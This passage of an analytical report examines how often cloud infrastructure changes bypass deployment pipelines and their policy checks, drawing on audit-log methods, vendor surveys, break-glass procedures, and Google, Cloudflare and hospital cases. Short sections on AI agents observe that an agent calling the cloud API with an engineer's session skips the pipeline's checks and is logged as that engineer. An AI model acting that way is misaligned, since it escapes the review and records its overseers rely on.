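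Some employees can choose a new session name when they switch from one role to another, so an administrator could avoid triggering the alert by leaving the email address out of the new name. Tetelman added a second alert for anyone who switches roles under a different session name.

He says the method covers 100% of manual actions. That is true only while the sign-on rule holds, and only for actions not on the exclusion list. The figure also depends on what counts as manual. A script that runs on a server under the server's own role has no email address in its session name, even if an engineer started it by hand.

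Datadog's studies probably use the 2019 version. They describe filtering for events performed manually "from the AWS Console", and the 2024 version works only where a company has set up its sign-on in a particular way, which Datadog could not assume for all its customers. If so, the count behind the 38% misses events from any console page with an unfamiliar user agent, the problem that made Tetelman give up on user agents.

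AWS has since added a field, sessionCredentialFromConsole, that might help. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, it appears in some events that originate from a console session. This partly meets Tetelman's 2019 request, but a search for the field would still miss commands an engineer runs with an ordinary access key.

Google Cloud's logs also record a user agent. Spacelift, which sells software for running infrastructure code, reports that this is a browser string for console actions and "google-cloud-sdk" for the command line and software libraries. It recommends searching for changes that came from the console and were not made by the pipeline's identity. This search excludes every command-line change. Removing the console condition would find more bypasses, but someone would then have to filter out the platform's own automation.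 Azure is harder to study this way because, according to Datadog, its activity logs don't record the user agent.

### Routes that the 38% leaves out

Opening a port from the command line has the same effect as opening it in the console, but Datadog's figure includes only the console change. The table compares the two detection methods with Datadog's counts, assuming that employees sign in as they do at Tetelman's company.

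| Route | 2019 method (user agent) | 2024 method (session name) | Datadog's studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console edit | Found, if the user agent is on the list | Found | Manual, if it is one of the nine events |
| Command typed by an employee | Missed | Found | Not counted as manual |
| Terraform run from an employee's laptop | Missed | Found | Counted as infrastructure as code |
| Script running under its own role | Missed | Missed | Not counted as manual |
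| AI agent using an employee's session on the command line | Missed | Found, but recorded as the employee | Not counted as manual |

The Terraform row affects the 80% as well as the 38%. Datadog identified infrastructure-as-code tools by their user agents, and Terraform has the same user agent on a laptop as in a pipeline. An organisation where every engineer applies Terraform from a laptop, without review or policy checks, would still count as using infrastructure as code. The 80% therefore measures which tools organisations use, and the share that puts every change through review and policy checks could be far lower.

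The session-name method classifies changes from the laptop correctly because it doesn't depend on which tool made them. It can't distinguish an engineer from an AI agent the engineer has started, since both use the same session. To count the agent's changes separately, an organisation would have to give the agent its own identity.

### Defining a bypass rate

A bypass rate is the share of deliberate changes in a given period that reached the control-plane API without passing the gate. "Deliberate" excludes routine platform automation, such as autoscaling. The bypassing changes and the total must be counted in the same unit, and the choice of unit greatly affects the rate.

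The following numbers are invented. In one month, a company's logs contain 12,000 successful calls that change something.

| Caller | Calls | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Platform automation | 9,000 | Left out |
| Pipeline role | 2,850 | 40 pipeline runs |
| People | 150 | 60 manual changes |

Excluding the automation leaves 3,000 deliberate calls. People made 150 of them, so 5% of the deliberate calls bypassed the policy check. But those 150 calls made up 60 separate changes, while the pipeline's 2,850 calls came from 40 runs. That makes 100 deliberate changes, of which 60% bypassed the check.

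Both percentages are correct. They differ because, on average, a pipeline run in the example makes about 71 calls and a manual change makes two or three. A manager who divided the 150 manual calls by all 12,000 calls would get 1.25% and might conclude that the gate was working almost perfectly.

The rate per change better measures how often people skip the policy checks, because for each change someone chose whether to use the pipeline. It still doesn't measure risk, since a single API call can open port 22 to the internet, while a harmless deployment can take hundreds of calls.

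CloudTrail records individual API calls, so they have to be grouped before anyone can count changes. Yang and colleagues faced this problem when they built a system for bringing infrastructure code up to date. Their raw logs contained reads, failed attempts and retries, and events could appear out of order because the provider collects them from different services and regions at different speeds. Operation names can also be misleading. CreateTags, for example, updates an existing resource. They used a language model to label each call as a create, delete, update, attach or detach, then grouped the calls by the resource they affected. Grouping by resource makes sense for rewriting code, but a bypass rate calculated this way would count one decision as several whenever an engineer created a network, a firewall group and a server together.

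A simpler method is to group by time, treating all of one person's calls within a few minutes as a single change, but the result depends on the length of the gap. In the invented example, if a longer gap merged the 60 manual changes into 20, the bypass rate would fall from 60% to 33% even though nobody had acted differently. Anyone publishing a rate would need to state the grouping rule, and preferably show the result under two or three others.

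The example assumes that every call under the pipeline role came from a run that passed the gate, but the cloud provider's log isn't enough to confirm this. If 10 of the 40 runs were really changes that engineers made from their laptops using the pipeline role, the bypass rate would rise to 70%. If those runs were of average size, the share of calls would rise from 5% to about 29%. To find such runs, an analyst has to match the pipeline role's calls to the deployment service's own record of which runs passed.

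A company could produce the number from its own records with the following steps:

1. Take the successful events that change something, and correct for those that the readOnly field mislabels.
2. Remove routine calls by the provider's own services and other platform automation. CloudTrail's invokedBy field identifies an AWS service that called on someone's behalf. A call like this may still carry out a person's request, so the field alone doesn't settle the matter.
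3. Divide the rest by caller. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* explains that each event includes the type of identity and, for temporary credentials, how the caller obtained them.
4. Match the pipeline role's calls to runs that passed the gate, and count any that don't match as bypasses.
5. Group the calls into changes under a stated rule.

The third step requires deciding how to classify changes made by scripts. A nightly script that deletes old disk snapshots under its own role is neither a person nor the pipeline. If nobody checked its changes against the policies, they count as bypasses, and one script that runs often could account for more of them than all the company's engineers combined.

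### The nearest published figures

No organisation appears to have published how often changes to its cloud infrastructure bypass the deployment pipeline. The closest figures come from an older study of network equipment. *Management Plane Analytics* (Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 850 networks belonging to one large online service provider, over 17 months from August 2013. Whenever the configuration of a device such as a switch, router, firewall or load balancer changed, a management system saved a copy of it, along with the login that made the change.

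The researchers counted a change as automated if the login belonged to one of the company's special accounts for automation. They counted all other changes as manual, including those made by scripts that ran under an engineer's ordinary login, so their figures understate automation. In 40% of the networks, at least half the changes were automated. In 10% of the networks, only 15% of changes were automated.

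Manual changes appear to have outnumbered automated ones in most of the networks, even though the company managed all of them under the same documented guidelines. The wide variation among the networks is probably the more useful finding, because a company-wide average would have hidden teams that worked almost entirely by hand.

The study can't be used to estimate how often changes bypass policy checks. It covers physical network equipment from more than a decade ago, and it separates manual changes from automated ones, though a script can skip every check and a colleague may have carefully reviewed a manual edit. Its grouping rule is still useful. Gember-Jacobson and colleagues counted changes to different devices in the same network as one "change event" if they happened within five minutes of each other. They chose five minutes because the operators said they finished most related changes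 within that time, and they showed how the number of events varied with windows from one to 30 minutes.

Google engineers have described the same kind of measurement without giving the underlying counts. Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, rank their team's routes to production. Most changes use automation, very few use a guided tool, and fewer still are single commands approved by a colleague. Direct emergency access is the rarest. After the team began to enforce this order as policy, its use of approved single commands fell by half from the year before. The speakers don't say how many commands that was, and these commands did go through a check, since each needed a colleague's approval. The result still shows that a team can track and reduce its manual changes. The speakers warn that their team's practice doesn't represent all of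 Google.

Large collections of the necessary data exist. In the talk *How We Used Statistics to Find Toil among 36,000 Changes*, Ratcliffe (2025), an engineer at the company Overmind, describes an analysis of nearly 37,000 infrastructure changes. The analysis looked for changes that were safe to approve automatically, so it addresses how much effort the checks take, not how often people avoid them.

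### Old keys, console logins and organisation-wide policies

Companies can also be measured by how easy they make it to bypass the deployment pipeline. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), updated in November with data mostly from September, covers the credentials that make a bypass possible and some of the policies that might prevent it.

Among AWS users with an active access key, 30% had a key more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. For Google Cloud's service accounts, which are identities for programs, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. For applications in Microsoft's identity service, it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13%. An access key works from any computer until someone disables it, so an old key left in a forgotten script or on a former colleague's laptop may still work. These figures don't measure how many of the old keys are used to change infrastructure,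 and some may only have permission to read.

In 37% of organisations in the study, at least some people logged in to the AWS console as IAM users, which are identities with their own long-lived passwords, instead of through single sign-on. The figure was 41% in 2025 and 45% in 2024. These logins don't necessarily lead to changes, since many people open the console only to look at something, but they do make manual changes harder to count. Tetelman's 2024 method requires a company to have no IAM users, so more than a third of the organisations would have to change how their staff sign in before adopting it.

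Among organisations that deploy to AWS with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, 46% used long-lived keys for at least some of their workflows. Someone who copies one of these keys can make changes from a laptop, and CloudTrail will attribute them to the pipeline. Datadog identified GitHub's calls by comparing their source addresses with the ranges that GitHub publishes. A company could use the same comparison to find calls made under the pipeline's identity from anywhere else.

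A data perimeter is a set of rules that allows requests only from trusted accounts or networks. Datadog reports that 2.3% of organisations enforce one with service control policies (SCPs), AWS's organisation-wide limits on callers, up from 0.7% in 2025. The figure for resource control policies (RCPs), which set limits on resources, is 0.4%, up from 0.1%. These figures exclude organisations that use SCPs or RCPs only for other purposes.

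Datadog identified data perimeters by searching for specific condition keys, such as those that check the caller's organisation, or the network address or private network a request came from. An SCP that lets only the pipeline role edit firewall rules would check the caller's role name with aws:PrincipalArn, which is not one of those keys. A company could use such a policy to force every firewall change through its pipeline, or use SCPs to stop anyone from deleting production databases, and still fall outside the 2.3%.

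The figures are also lower because the denominator includes every organisation with at least one SCP, RCP, storage bucket or private network endpoint. Storage buckets are so common that this must be nearly every AWS customer. Of these organisations, 47% had a data perimeter in the policy of at least one storage bucket. Most companies that restrict where requests can come from seem to do it one resource at a time, which protects the data in a particular bucket but doesn't stop someone from opening a port.

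Most of the organisations could use SCPs, since 96% had joined their accounts with AWS Organizations, which provides SCPs. But 14%, up from 9% a year earlier, were running servers in the management account, where SCPs don't apply.

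## What engineers report in surveys

Activity logs record changes but not the reasons for them, and Datadog's 38% covers only changes made in the console. Survey respondents can describe changes made by any route, why they made them, and what went wrong afterwards. The most direct survey figure comes from Firefly (2026), a company that sells drift detection, which reports that 48% of teams make out-of-band changes to production several times a week. Firefly has published little about who answered or exactly what it asked.

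### Who answered Firefly's surveys

The download page for Firefly's *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) gives the number of respondents only as "hundreds" of infrastructure professionals (IaC is infrastructure as code). Firefly's *Why Infrastructure-as-Code (IaC) — and Why Now?* (2024) gave a sample of 350 IT professionals. If Firefly had picked those 350 people at random, the 48% would have a sampling error of about five percentage points either way, but that estimate doesn't apply if the respondents selected themselves.

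The survey for Firefly's *2025 State of Infrastructure as Code* (2025) was an open web form that took six minutes to fill in and offered a raffle for a Nintendo Switch 2. Firefly told respondents that it would combine their answers with data on how customers use its product, so some of the report's findings may not be survey results.

If Firefly recruited people the same way in 2026, the 48% could be too high or too low. Engineers with a bad drift problem have more reason to follow a company that sells drift detection and answer its survey. But people who volunteer for a survey about infrastructure as code are probably more enthusiastic about it than most engineers, and some won't want to admit how often they skip it.

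Firefly's examples of out-of-band changes are console changes, command-line commands and manual modifications that "bypass IaC entirely". Changes made by running Terraform from a laptop don't fit that description, even though they may also skip policy checks. If respondents saw the same wording, the 48% figure doesn't include those changes.

### Why Firefly's 48% and Datadog's 38% can't confirm each other

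The two figures look close enough to support each other, but they measure different things.

| | Firefly's 48% | Datadog's 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | Teams | Organisations using AWS |
| Evidence | Respondents' own accounts | CloudTrail logs |
| Threshold | Out-of-band changes several times a week | At least one event in every monitored account |
| Date | 2026 | March 2025, in the latest edition |
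| Routes | Console, command line and other manual changes | Console only |
| Types of change | Any | Nine, all of which create or add something |
| Link to production | The respondent's judgement | An assumption that each customer monitors at least one production account |

Firefly's 48% and Datadog's 38% measure different things, so even a Datadog figure of 10% or 90% would give little reason to doubt Firefly's. A team that resizes production servers from the command line every day would count toward Firefly's figure but not Datadog's. A company with one AWS account, where someone creates a single login key in the console, would count only toward Datadog's.

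Neither figure is a bypass rate, which also depends on how often teams use the pipeline. Pulumi, which sells an infrastructure-as-code tool, surveyed 510 engineers for its *State of Agentic Infrastructure 2026* (2026) and found that 56% deploy infrastructure changes to production weekly or less often. A team on that schedule that also makes out-of-band changes several times a week bypasses its pipeline more often than it uses it. The number of teams that do both is unknown because the two results come from different samples.

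### When there is no code to change

Some out-of-band changes can't be made through code because the infrastructure they affect isn't defined in code. Firefly's *The State of IaC 2025* (2025) reports that 89% of respondents had adopted infrastructure as code but only 6% had complete coverage, so at least 83% used it for only part of their infrastructure. The 89% is probably high, since people who use infrastructure as code are more likely to answer such a survey, but Datadog also found wide adoption in its logs, at 80% of organisations on AWS.

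An unmanaged resource has no code to edit. Before an engineer could change it through the pipeline, someone would have to describe it in code and bring it under Terraform's control, which is a lot of work for one small fix. In Firefly's *Cloud resilience is IaC's #1 benefit in 2026* (2026), respondents ranked this conversion of old console-built infrastructure as their biggest obstacle, ahead of skills gaps and fragmented tools. So part of the 48% may come from old infrastructure that nobody has converted, and stricter rules about using the pipeline wouldn't fix that.

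Using the pipeline doesn't guarantee a policy check. Firefly reports that 26% of respondents run comprehensive automated checks before a change takes effect, while 37% rely on a person's review and 6% have no validation. Pulumi reports a higher figure, with 54% using policy-as-code in their pipelines, perhaps because a team with a single automated rule can answer yes. For the other 46%, who have no policy gate in their pipelines, an out-of-band change skips at most a human review.

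### Reasons and mistaken beliefs

The best evidence on motives is older and comes from the developers of driftctl, an open-source drift detector that CloudSkiff first released in December 2020. Help Net Security's *Infrastructure drift* reports that they questioned infrastructure teams before the release, and that changes made outside the code were one of the teams' most pressing problems.

Stephane Jourdan, who co-founded driftctl, described the research in a talk for HashiCorp. His team gathered more than 50 interviews and more than 150 survey responses from teams of all sizes in Europe and the United States. The published accounts contain very few numbers. *DevSecOps, IaC Drift & Driftctl* (Jourdan, 2021), a slide deck, states that "almost everyone" had experienced drift recently but gives no percentage, and then promotes the tool. The reasons people gave are more useful.

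driftctl's team previewed the findings in The Chief I/O's *Why you should take care of infrastructure drift*. Two of the most common causes of drift were console changes that nobody copied into the code, and changes that people applied to one environment but not the others. What surprised the team was how often scripts and applications caused drift by calling the provider's API. They also heard that a strict pipeline process is hard to follow when production has an urgent problem, which is the first reason that engineers gave Yang and colleagues too.

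In *Newsflash*, the transcript of another of his talks (driftctl, 2021), Jourdan also says that some people keep console access because they are the boss or the customer. He adds that a team that knows Google Cloud well may have to run a project on Azure, and then fall back on bad habits. He also describes people changing things in the console, copying the changes into Terraform, and running it with access keys on their own laptops. Firefly's description doesn't mention running Terraform from a laptop.

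Most of the teams first responded to drift by restricting access to production, in some cases to the team lead alone. On teams where developers didn't know infrastructure as code, a small change could mean a long wait in a ticket queue. These restrictions probably reduce console edits, but they also give people a reason to look for a faster way to make changes.

In one of Jourdan's stories, which he simplified for the talk, an intern with read-only access complained that his key didn't work. The infrastructure team was in a hurry, so someone deactivated the key in the console and created another, meaning to add it to the code shortly. An hour later the intern was still stuck, so they gave him administrator rights, planning to remove them soon. They assumed Terraform would flag the changes if they forgot. It didn't, because it had no record of the new key or permission, and nobody noticed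 for weeks that the intern had an administrator's key.

CloudTrail would have recorded both changes, but not the team's mistaken belief that they would get a warning, which made the shortcut seem safe. In another story, a temporary firewall rule opened a network to the whole internet. The team again expected Terraform to report it, and the rule stayed in place for weeks or months.

### Incidents that engineers blame on drift

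According to Firefly's 2026 results, 35% of respondents tied drift to multiple costly production incidents in the past year. On the download page, a third tied it to "a costly production incident" and 8% had significant downtime. The share with at least one incident can't be smaller than the share with several, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. Other figures differ between the pages by only a point or two.

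Respondents judged the causes of drift themselves. Some of the drift may not have come from someone bypassing the pipeline, since autoscalers and provider defaults also cause drift. One of driftctl's interviewees was locked out of Azure when a default authentication setting changed from true to false on the provider's side.

One in five of Firefly's respondents had no process for detecting or fixing drift. Those teams would mostly learn of it when something broke, and even then might not recognise the cause. Only 7% could fix drift in under an hour through automation, though some of the other 93% may fix it just as quickly by hand, for example by reversing a bad console edit.

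Pulumi's respondents seem less worried. When asked for their biggest technical challenge in managing infrastructure, 10% chose configuration drift, behind consistency between environments (28%), cost (24%), security (20%) and debugging failed deployments (12%). Pulumi sells a broader product than Firefly, so it had less reason to emphasize drift. The 10% may be a little low because some of driftctl's interviewees used "drift" to mean differences between staging and production, which Pulumi listed separately as consistency. Drift can also cause expensive incidents for engineers who consider something else their biggest challenge.

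### What teams let AI agents do

Pulumi asked respondents whether they let AI agents change production infrastructure:

- 62% said yes, with approval.
- 19% said yes, autonomously.
- 9% said only outside production.
- 10% said no.

Pulumi concludes that "a human still signs off before production". That is true of most teams in the sample, but nearly a quarter of the teams that let agents change production let them do it autonomously.

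"With approval" covers two very different arrangements. In one, the agent opens a pull request, a colleague approves it, and the pipeline checks and applies the change. In the other, an engineer types "yes" in a terminal and the agent calls the control-plane API with the engineer's own session, so the change skips the pipeline's checks. "Autonomously" is ambiguous in the same way, since an agent could merge code by itself and still leave deployment to the pipeline. Pulumi published no question about agents' credentials, so its results can't show how many agents have direct credentials.

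The sample also limits what readers can conclude about infrastructure specialists. The largest group of respondents, 35%, works on product or application development, and 65% of all respondents work at software companies. Pulumi doesn't say how it found the respondents.

A more basic problem is that Pulumi's report describes one of its results in two different ways. It first says that 45% of respondents reported that agents do at least half of their infrastructure work. Later, it presents the same answers as the share of infrastructure code that AI generates. Only 29% said they use AI to write infrastructure code, so the second reading can't be right for many of the 45%. The first is more plausible because 70% use AI for code review and 56% for security scanning, but it is hard to know how respondents converted this help into a percentage of their work.

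Firefly reports that 46% of teams use AI for infrastructure automation in production or advanced pilots, though the figure is 44% on its download page. In the previous year's survey, 42% had no plans to use AI. The 46% could include teams whose AI tools only review code or suggest fixes, so it doesn't measure how many teams have agents that can change production.

In Firefly's survey, 34% of respondents would trust agents to make autonomous production changes, "even with guardrails". Pulumi found that 63% agreed with the statement "I trust AI agents to make production infrastructure changes." The wording probably explains much of the gap. Pulumi's statement doesn't mention autonomy, so an engineer who wants to approve every change could still agree with it, and people tend to agree with survey statements. Each result also suits its sponsor, since Firefly sells controls on what agents do and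 Pulumi sells an agent that waits for approval.

The published figures don't establish Firefly's claim that nearly half of teams run AI on infrastructure they wouldn't fully trust it to govern. If 46% of respondents use AI and 66% don't trust it to act alone, then between 12% and 46% fall into both groups. The overlap reaches 46% only if nobody who uses AI trusts it to act alone.

When Firefly asked what would increase trust, 52% of respondents chose detailed approval steps, 48% a better view of what agents do, 43% audit trails and 37% the ability to undo changes. A pipeline already provides most of these for changes that go through it.

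A third vendor survey, conducted by the research firm Panterra Group for Spacelift, asked 406 IT decision makers about incidents, all at North American organisations with more than 250 employees. According to the DevOps.com article *Survey surfaces rise in IT incidents attributable to AI coding tools*, 93% said they had experienced at least one infrastructure incident caused by reliance on AI tools. But only 20% track the error rates of AI-generated changes, so most must have relied on judgement when they blamed AI. Firefly's respondents were apparently less sure. Many could not say definitively whether AI had caused recent incidents, according to Infosec Conferences' *The State of IaC in 2026* (2026), a notice for a Firefly webinar.

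Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026) mostly covers AI-written code, which may still pass through a pipeline. A third of respondents would apply AI-generated Terraform to production without any review, and another 43% would review it only minimally. In the same survey, 86% of infrastructure leaders were confident in their AI governance, though only 30% had a formal policy. If people skip reviews this often, the pipeline's automated checks are the main safeguard left, and an agent that calls the API directly bypasses those too.

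### Surveys from organisations that don't sell drift tools

Every survey that asks engineers how often they make out-of-band changes appears to come from an organisation with a product to sell in this market. The nearest independent evidence is about AI agents. *Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in the site's 2025 survey. The figure for software architects was 52%. These results support the vendors' claim that use is growing quickly, but they cover every kind of work, so they include developers whose agents only write tests.

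The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) is a non-profit that looks after Kubernetes and other open-source projects. Its *State of Cloud Native Development Q1 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 12,500 people by the research company SlashData. It covers practices such as immutable infrastructure, which means replacing servers instead of altering them. Knowing that a team follows this practice doesn't show how often someone logs in and changes a server anyway.

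A better survey would not be hard to design. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, asks in its *Survey Questions* how often an organisation deploys code. The answers range from less than once every six months to several times a day, with a separate "don't know" option. The same scale would work for out-of-band changes if the survey asked about each route separately and also asked how often the team deploys through its pipeline. The "don't know" option would be particularly useful because a fifth of Firefly's respondents had no process for finding such changes.

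## Emergency access: how it works and how often it is used

Break-glass access is the only out-of-band route that organisations build on purpose. It lets a few people bypass normal restrictions in an emergency, provided every use leaves a record for someone to review. Counting those records would show how often engineers need to go around the pipeline, but no company appears to have published a count for its cloud infrastructure. The best audit evidence comes from hospitals, where staff overrode limits on access to patient records so often that researchers did not regard the overrides as exceptions.

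### Failures in production and failures of the login system

Engineers use "break-glass" for two situations that AWS treats separately. In the first, production is failing, and the on-call engineer can sign in but lacks permission to make the fix. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends temporary elevation for most incident response, in which the engineer requests more permissions and, once someone approves, receives credentials that expire. If the work outlasts the credentials, the engineer has to ask again.

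In the second, people can't sign in the usual way. AWS's *Break glass access* lists cases for emergency access that include a failure of the identity provider (the system staff sign in through), a security incident involving that provider, a failure of AWS's own sign-on service, and a disaster in which the organisation loses its whole cloud or identity team. It doesn't list ordinary production outages. Powerpipe's *Benchmark* reproduces broader AWS wording that also covers an "automated process or pipeline issue".

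Changes made under either arrangement skip the pipeline's policy gate. A colleague who approves temporary elevation approves the engineer's access for a period, usually without a plan showing what the engineer will do.

### One emergency change, step by step

Suppose a production service on AWS is failing, single sign-on is down, and the fix is an edit to a firewall rule. To make the edit, someone must already have emergency access. In AWS's design, that person reaches the affected account through the organisation's management account. Microsoft recommends having two or more emergency accounts, for use only when normal administrative accounts don't work. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, recommends generally limiting emergency access to the site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep a service running.

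The people who control emergency access may not know who should get it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process* covers emergency access to AWS and GitHub. The operations team that runs it says it rarely knows who should have access to what. The team suggests that other teams arrange with it in advance who is authorised and how to verify them.

Emergency access must not depend on the system that has failed. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails* describes a payment technology company that built an emergency path to its Kubernetes clusters that doesn't use any external identity system. The company tested the path across more than 50 AWS accounts before moving the clusters to a different AWS organisation, and the move caused no lockouts. This is good evidence that the path worked in tests, but the company apparently never needed it in a real identity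 outage.

The session should then end automatically. arc42's *Least privilege*, a page on software quality, gives sample requirements: an approved ticket for every escalation, expiry within four hours and a completed review within two business days. For permanent emergency accounts, which have no such expiry, Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends changing the credentials every 90 days and immediately after staff changes.

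Microsoft recommends that organisations detect, log and investigate every use of an emergency account, so signing in to one should trigger an alert. It also recommends testing the accounts every quarter. Without these tests, an organisation may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired or that the alert doesn't work.

CloudTrail records the firewall edit, but work inside a server leaves a much weaker record. Barrett and colleagues point out that logging the start of an interactive session reveals little about what the person did, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade tools that record typed commands. Even a full transcript can be hard to audit, because some programs redraw the whole screen, so the reviewer has to replay the session to read it.

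Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team review the past week's emergency sessions at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice someone who keeps using emergency access to reach a resource they don't need. Google leaves the search for outside attackers to a central team, which can connect odd events across several teams. Google also attaches a ticket or case number to logged events so that software can check whether an action fits the case, which is much harder with free-text explanations.

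The last step is to copy the change into the infrastructure code so that the next Terraform run doesn't undo it. The engineer edits the file to match the new firewall rule and runs a plan, which should show nothing left to change. If the emergency fix created a new resource, the team also has to import it into Terraform's state file or delete it. A policy check that reads the whole configuration now evaluates the emergency change for the first time, and if the change fails that check, the team may need a different permanent fix.

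### Checks that remain during an emergency session

Emergency access always lifts the pipeline check, but the checks at the API mostly remain unless an administrator has made an exception.

| Check | During an emergency session |
|---|---|
| Pipeline policy gate | Lifted |
| Approval by a second person | Depends on the procedure, and often lifted if the approval system is down |
| Permissions of the emergency role | Remain, but are usually broad |
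| AWS service control policies | Remain in member accounts, unless they exempt the emergency role |
| Azure Policy and Google Cloud custom constraints | Remain, because they test the resource and not the caller |
| Kubernetes admission control | Remains, unless an administrator has exempted the account |
| Activity log | Remains |

On Azure or Google Cloud, a well-written rule against opening port 22 to the internet would stop even someone with emergency access, but a typical emergency role on AWS could open the port.

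The remaining checks constrain an emergency account only if it cannot change them. In Microsoft's cloud, a company's emergency accounts hold the Global Administrator role, which governs the company's user directory. A Global Administrator can also take control of the company's Azure subscriptions, and could then exempt a resource from Azure Policy. This takes extra steps, so it is unlikely to happen by accident, and each step leaves a record.

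NVISO's *Emergency accounts last call* (2024) reports that from 15 October 2024 Microsoft would require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity, for everyone signing in to the Azure portal and two other administration sites, even with emergency accounts. On Microsoft's forum, JLaw (*Mandatory MFA for break-glass account vs Conditional Access policies*, 2024) asked how this fits the advice to exclude at least one emergency account from all Conditional Access policies, the customer's own rules for sign-in. The two are compatible if Microsoft enforces its requirement separately from those policies. The excluded account then still needs the second proof of identity, but a mistake in the customer's rules can't lock everyone out.

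### Google's Zero Touch Production

Google has gone further than most companies in removing people's direct access to production. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes its Zero Touch Prod project, which requires every production change to be made by automation, validated beforehand by software, or made through an audited break-glass mechanism.

When an engineer needs to run a command, they send it through a safe proxy, a program between engineers and the production systems. To stop a job on Google's servers, for example, the engineer sends the usual command to the proxy. The proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, and waits for someone in a second group to approve it. It then runs the command and returns the result. Google configured the servers to reject administrative commands from anywhere else, except during break-glass use.

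*Zero Touch Prod*, a 2019 conference talk by Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka, uses a simple calculation to show why large companies need to limit access. An on-call rotation needs about 14 people, so 100 services would give 1,400 people dangerous access. If each person has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one outage is under 1.4% for a single team but more than 75% for all 1,400 people. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the calculation treats mistakes as independent, but it still shows how a risk that looks negligible to each team can become large for the company.

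Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of all the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka explain the method:

1. Google set criteria for which outages were in scope.
2. Staff applied the criteria to a sample of post-mortems, the written analyses that follow an outage.
3. They extrapolated the findings to all post-mortems.

The book gives the result as a share of "all Google-evaluated outages", but the talk gives it as a share of "all outages in scope". If the criteria excluded many outages, the share of all outages would be smaller. For example, if only half were in scope, the 13% would be 6.5%. Neither source gives the sample size or separates outages that the project would have prevented from those it would only have made less severe.

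The estimate also depends on Google's judgement of what would have happened under a system it was promoting internally. It doesn't show how many outages came from people bypassing a pipeline, because Zero Touch Prod also puts safety checks and speed limits on automation. The speakers report that the savings from fewer outages significantly exceeded the cost of adopting the system, but they give no amounts. It isn't clear whether the estimate allows for outages that the new proxies might cause or prolong.

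Google also prepared for failures of the proxies, giving engineers only as much extra freedom as each failure requires. If the approval service is down, an engineer can contact its on-call staff or give a written reason and ask to act alone, which should probably alert the security team. If the proxy is running but something it depends on is unavailable, its operators can switch it to an emergency mode that, for instance, stores logs locally. If the proxy is down, the engineer can request temporary membership of a group with direct access.

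Beekley and Bird write that nobody on their team at Google has standing access that lets them change production alone. The team ranks its routes to production, and members may use the last one only when an incident requires an immediate change, the tools are unavailable or unable to make it, and the system for approving single commands is down. The person must also be someone who should have access to that resource. Afterwards, a member of another team asks them for the reason.

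Beekley and Bird's team practises emergency access regularly, so any count of its use would need to leave out the drills. A company with two emergency accounts that tests each one quarterly, as Microsoft recommends, will sign in to them eight times a year without any emergency. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest a more useful measure, which is how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency.

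### Cloudflare's wider emergency routes

Cloudflare, which runs a global network that delivers and protects websites, found that its restrictions were too tight. The network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025, and on 5 December it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. According to *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from that December, the company's security systems slowed both repairs by keeping staff out of the tools they needed.

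Circular dependencies made this worse. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a network outage can also cut off the tools for repairing it. Customers had a similar problem in November, when the login page for Cloudflare's dashboard relied on Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down. Customers who weren't already signed in and had no API access token couldn't change their settings.

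According to Cloudflare's 2026 *Code Orange* follow-up, only a handful of people could previously use the company's emergency routes, which reached a limited set of tools. Cloudflare reviewed the tools that staff need for diagnosis and production changes, then built backup ways to authorise people for 18 important services. More than 200 people took part in an emergency drill on 7 April 2026.

While reducing the obstacles to emergency changes, Cloudflare also added checks to ordinary ones. Both outages began with a configuration change that reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare already released software in stages, with automatic checks at each stage, but had not done the same for configuration. It now releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong.

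Cloudflare doesn't report how many minutes the access problems added to each outage, or how often staff have used the emergency routes since. Its account is good evidence that tight restrictions can slow a repair, but it can't show whether wider access will lead to more careless use. Giving more people emergency access also creates more user accounts for an attacker to steal.

### What hospital audit logs show

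Hospitals have used break-glass access to patient records for decades. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual procedure, which lets a clinician override access limits in a true emergency. The clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later. As written, this procedure closely resembles the cloud one.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic record system and found that uses of the override were "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was also huge, and the reasons given for using the override were often pre-defined or uninformative, so a reviewer would have struggled to find misuse.

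*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) reports that in Norway, "self-authorization", another name for the override, involved about 50% of 100,000 records and about 45% of users. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the first figure refers to patients' files or to individual accesses, which could differ greatly. For example, if staff open a file 20 times during a patient's stay and use the override once, the file counts as overridden, but only 5% of the accesses were overrides. The 45% counts people, so it gives little indication of how often each of them used the override.

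This is probably because the normal limits didn't fit the work. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that care is often unpredictable and hard to translate into strict rules, and concludes that access should follow the process of caring for a patient. Norwegian health-sector guidance, *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, takes a similar approach. It bases access on a clinician's actual involvement with the patient, with the treatment decision noted in the record, and requires staff to indicate explicitly when access is for emergency care.

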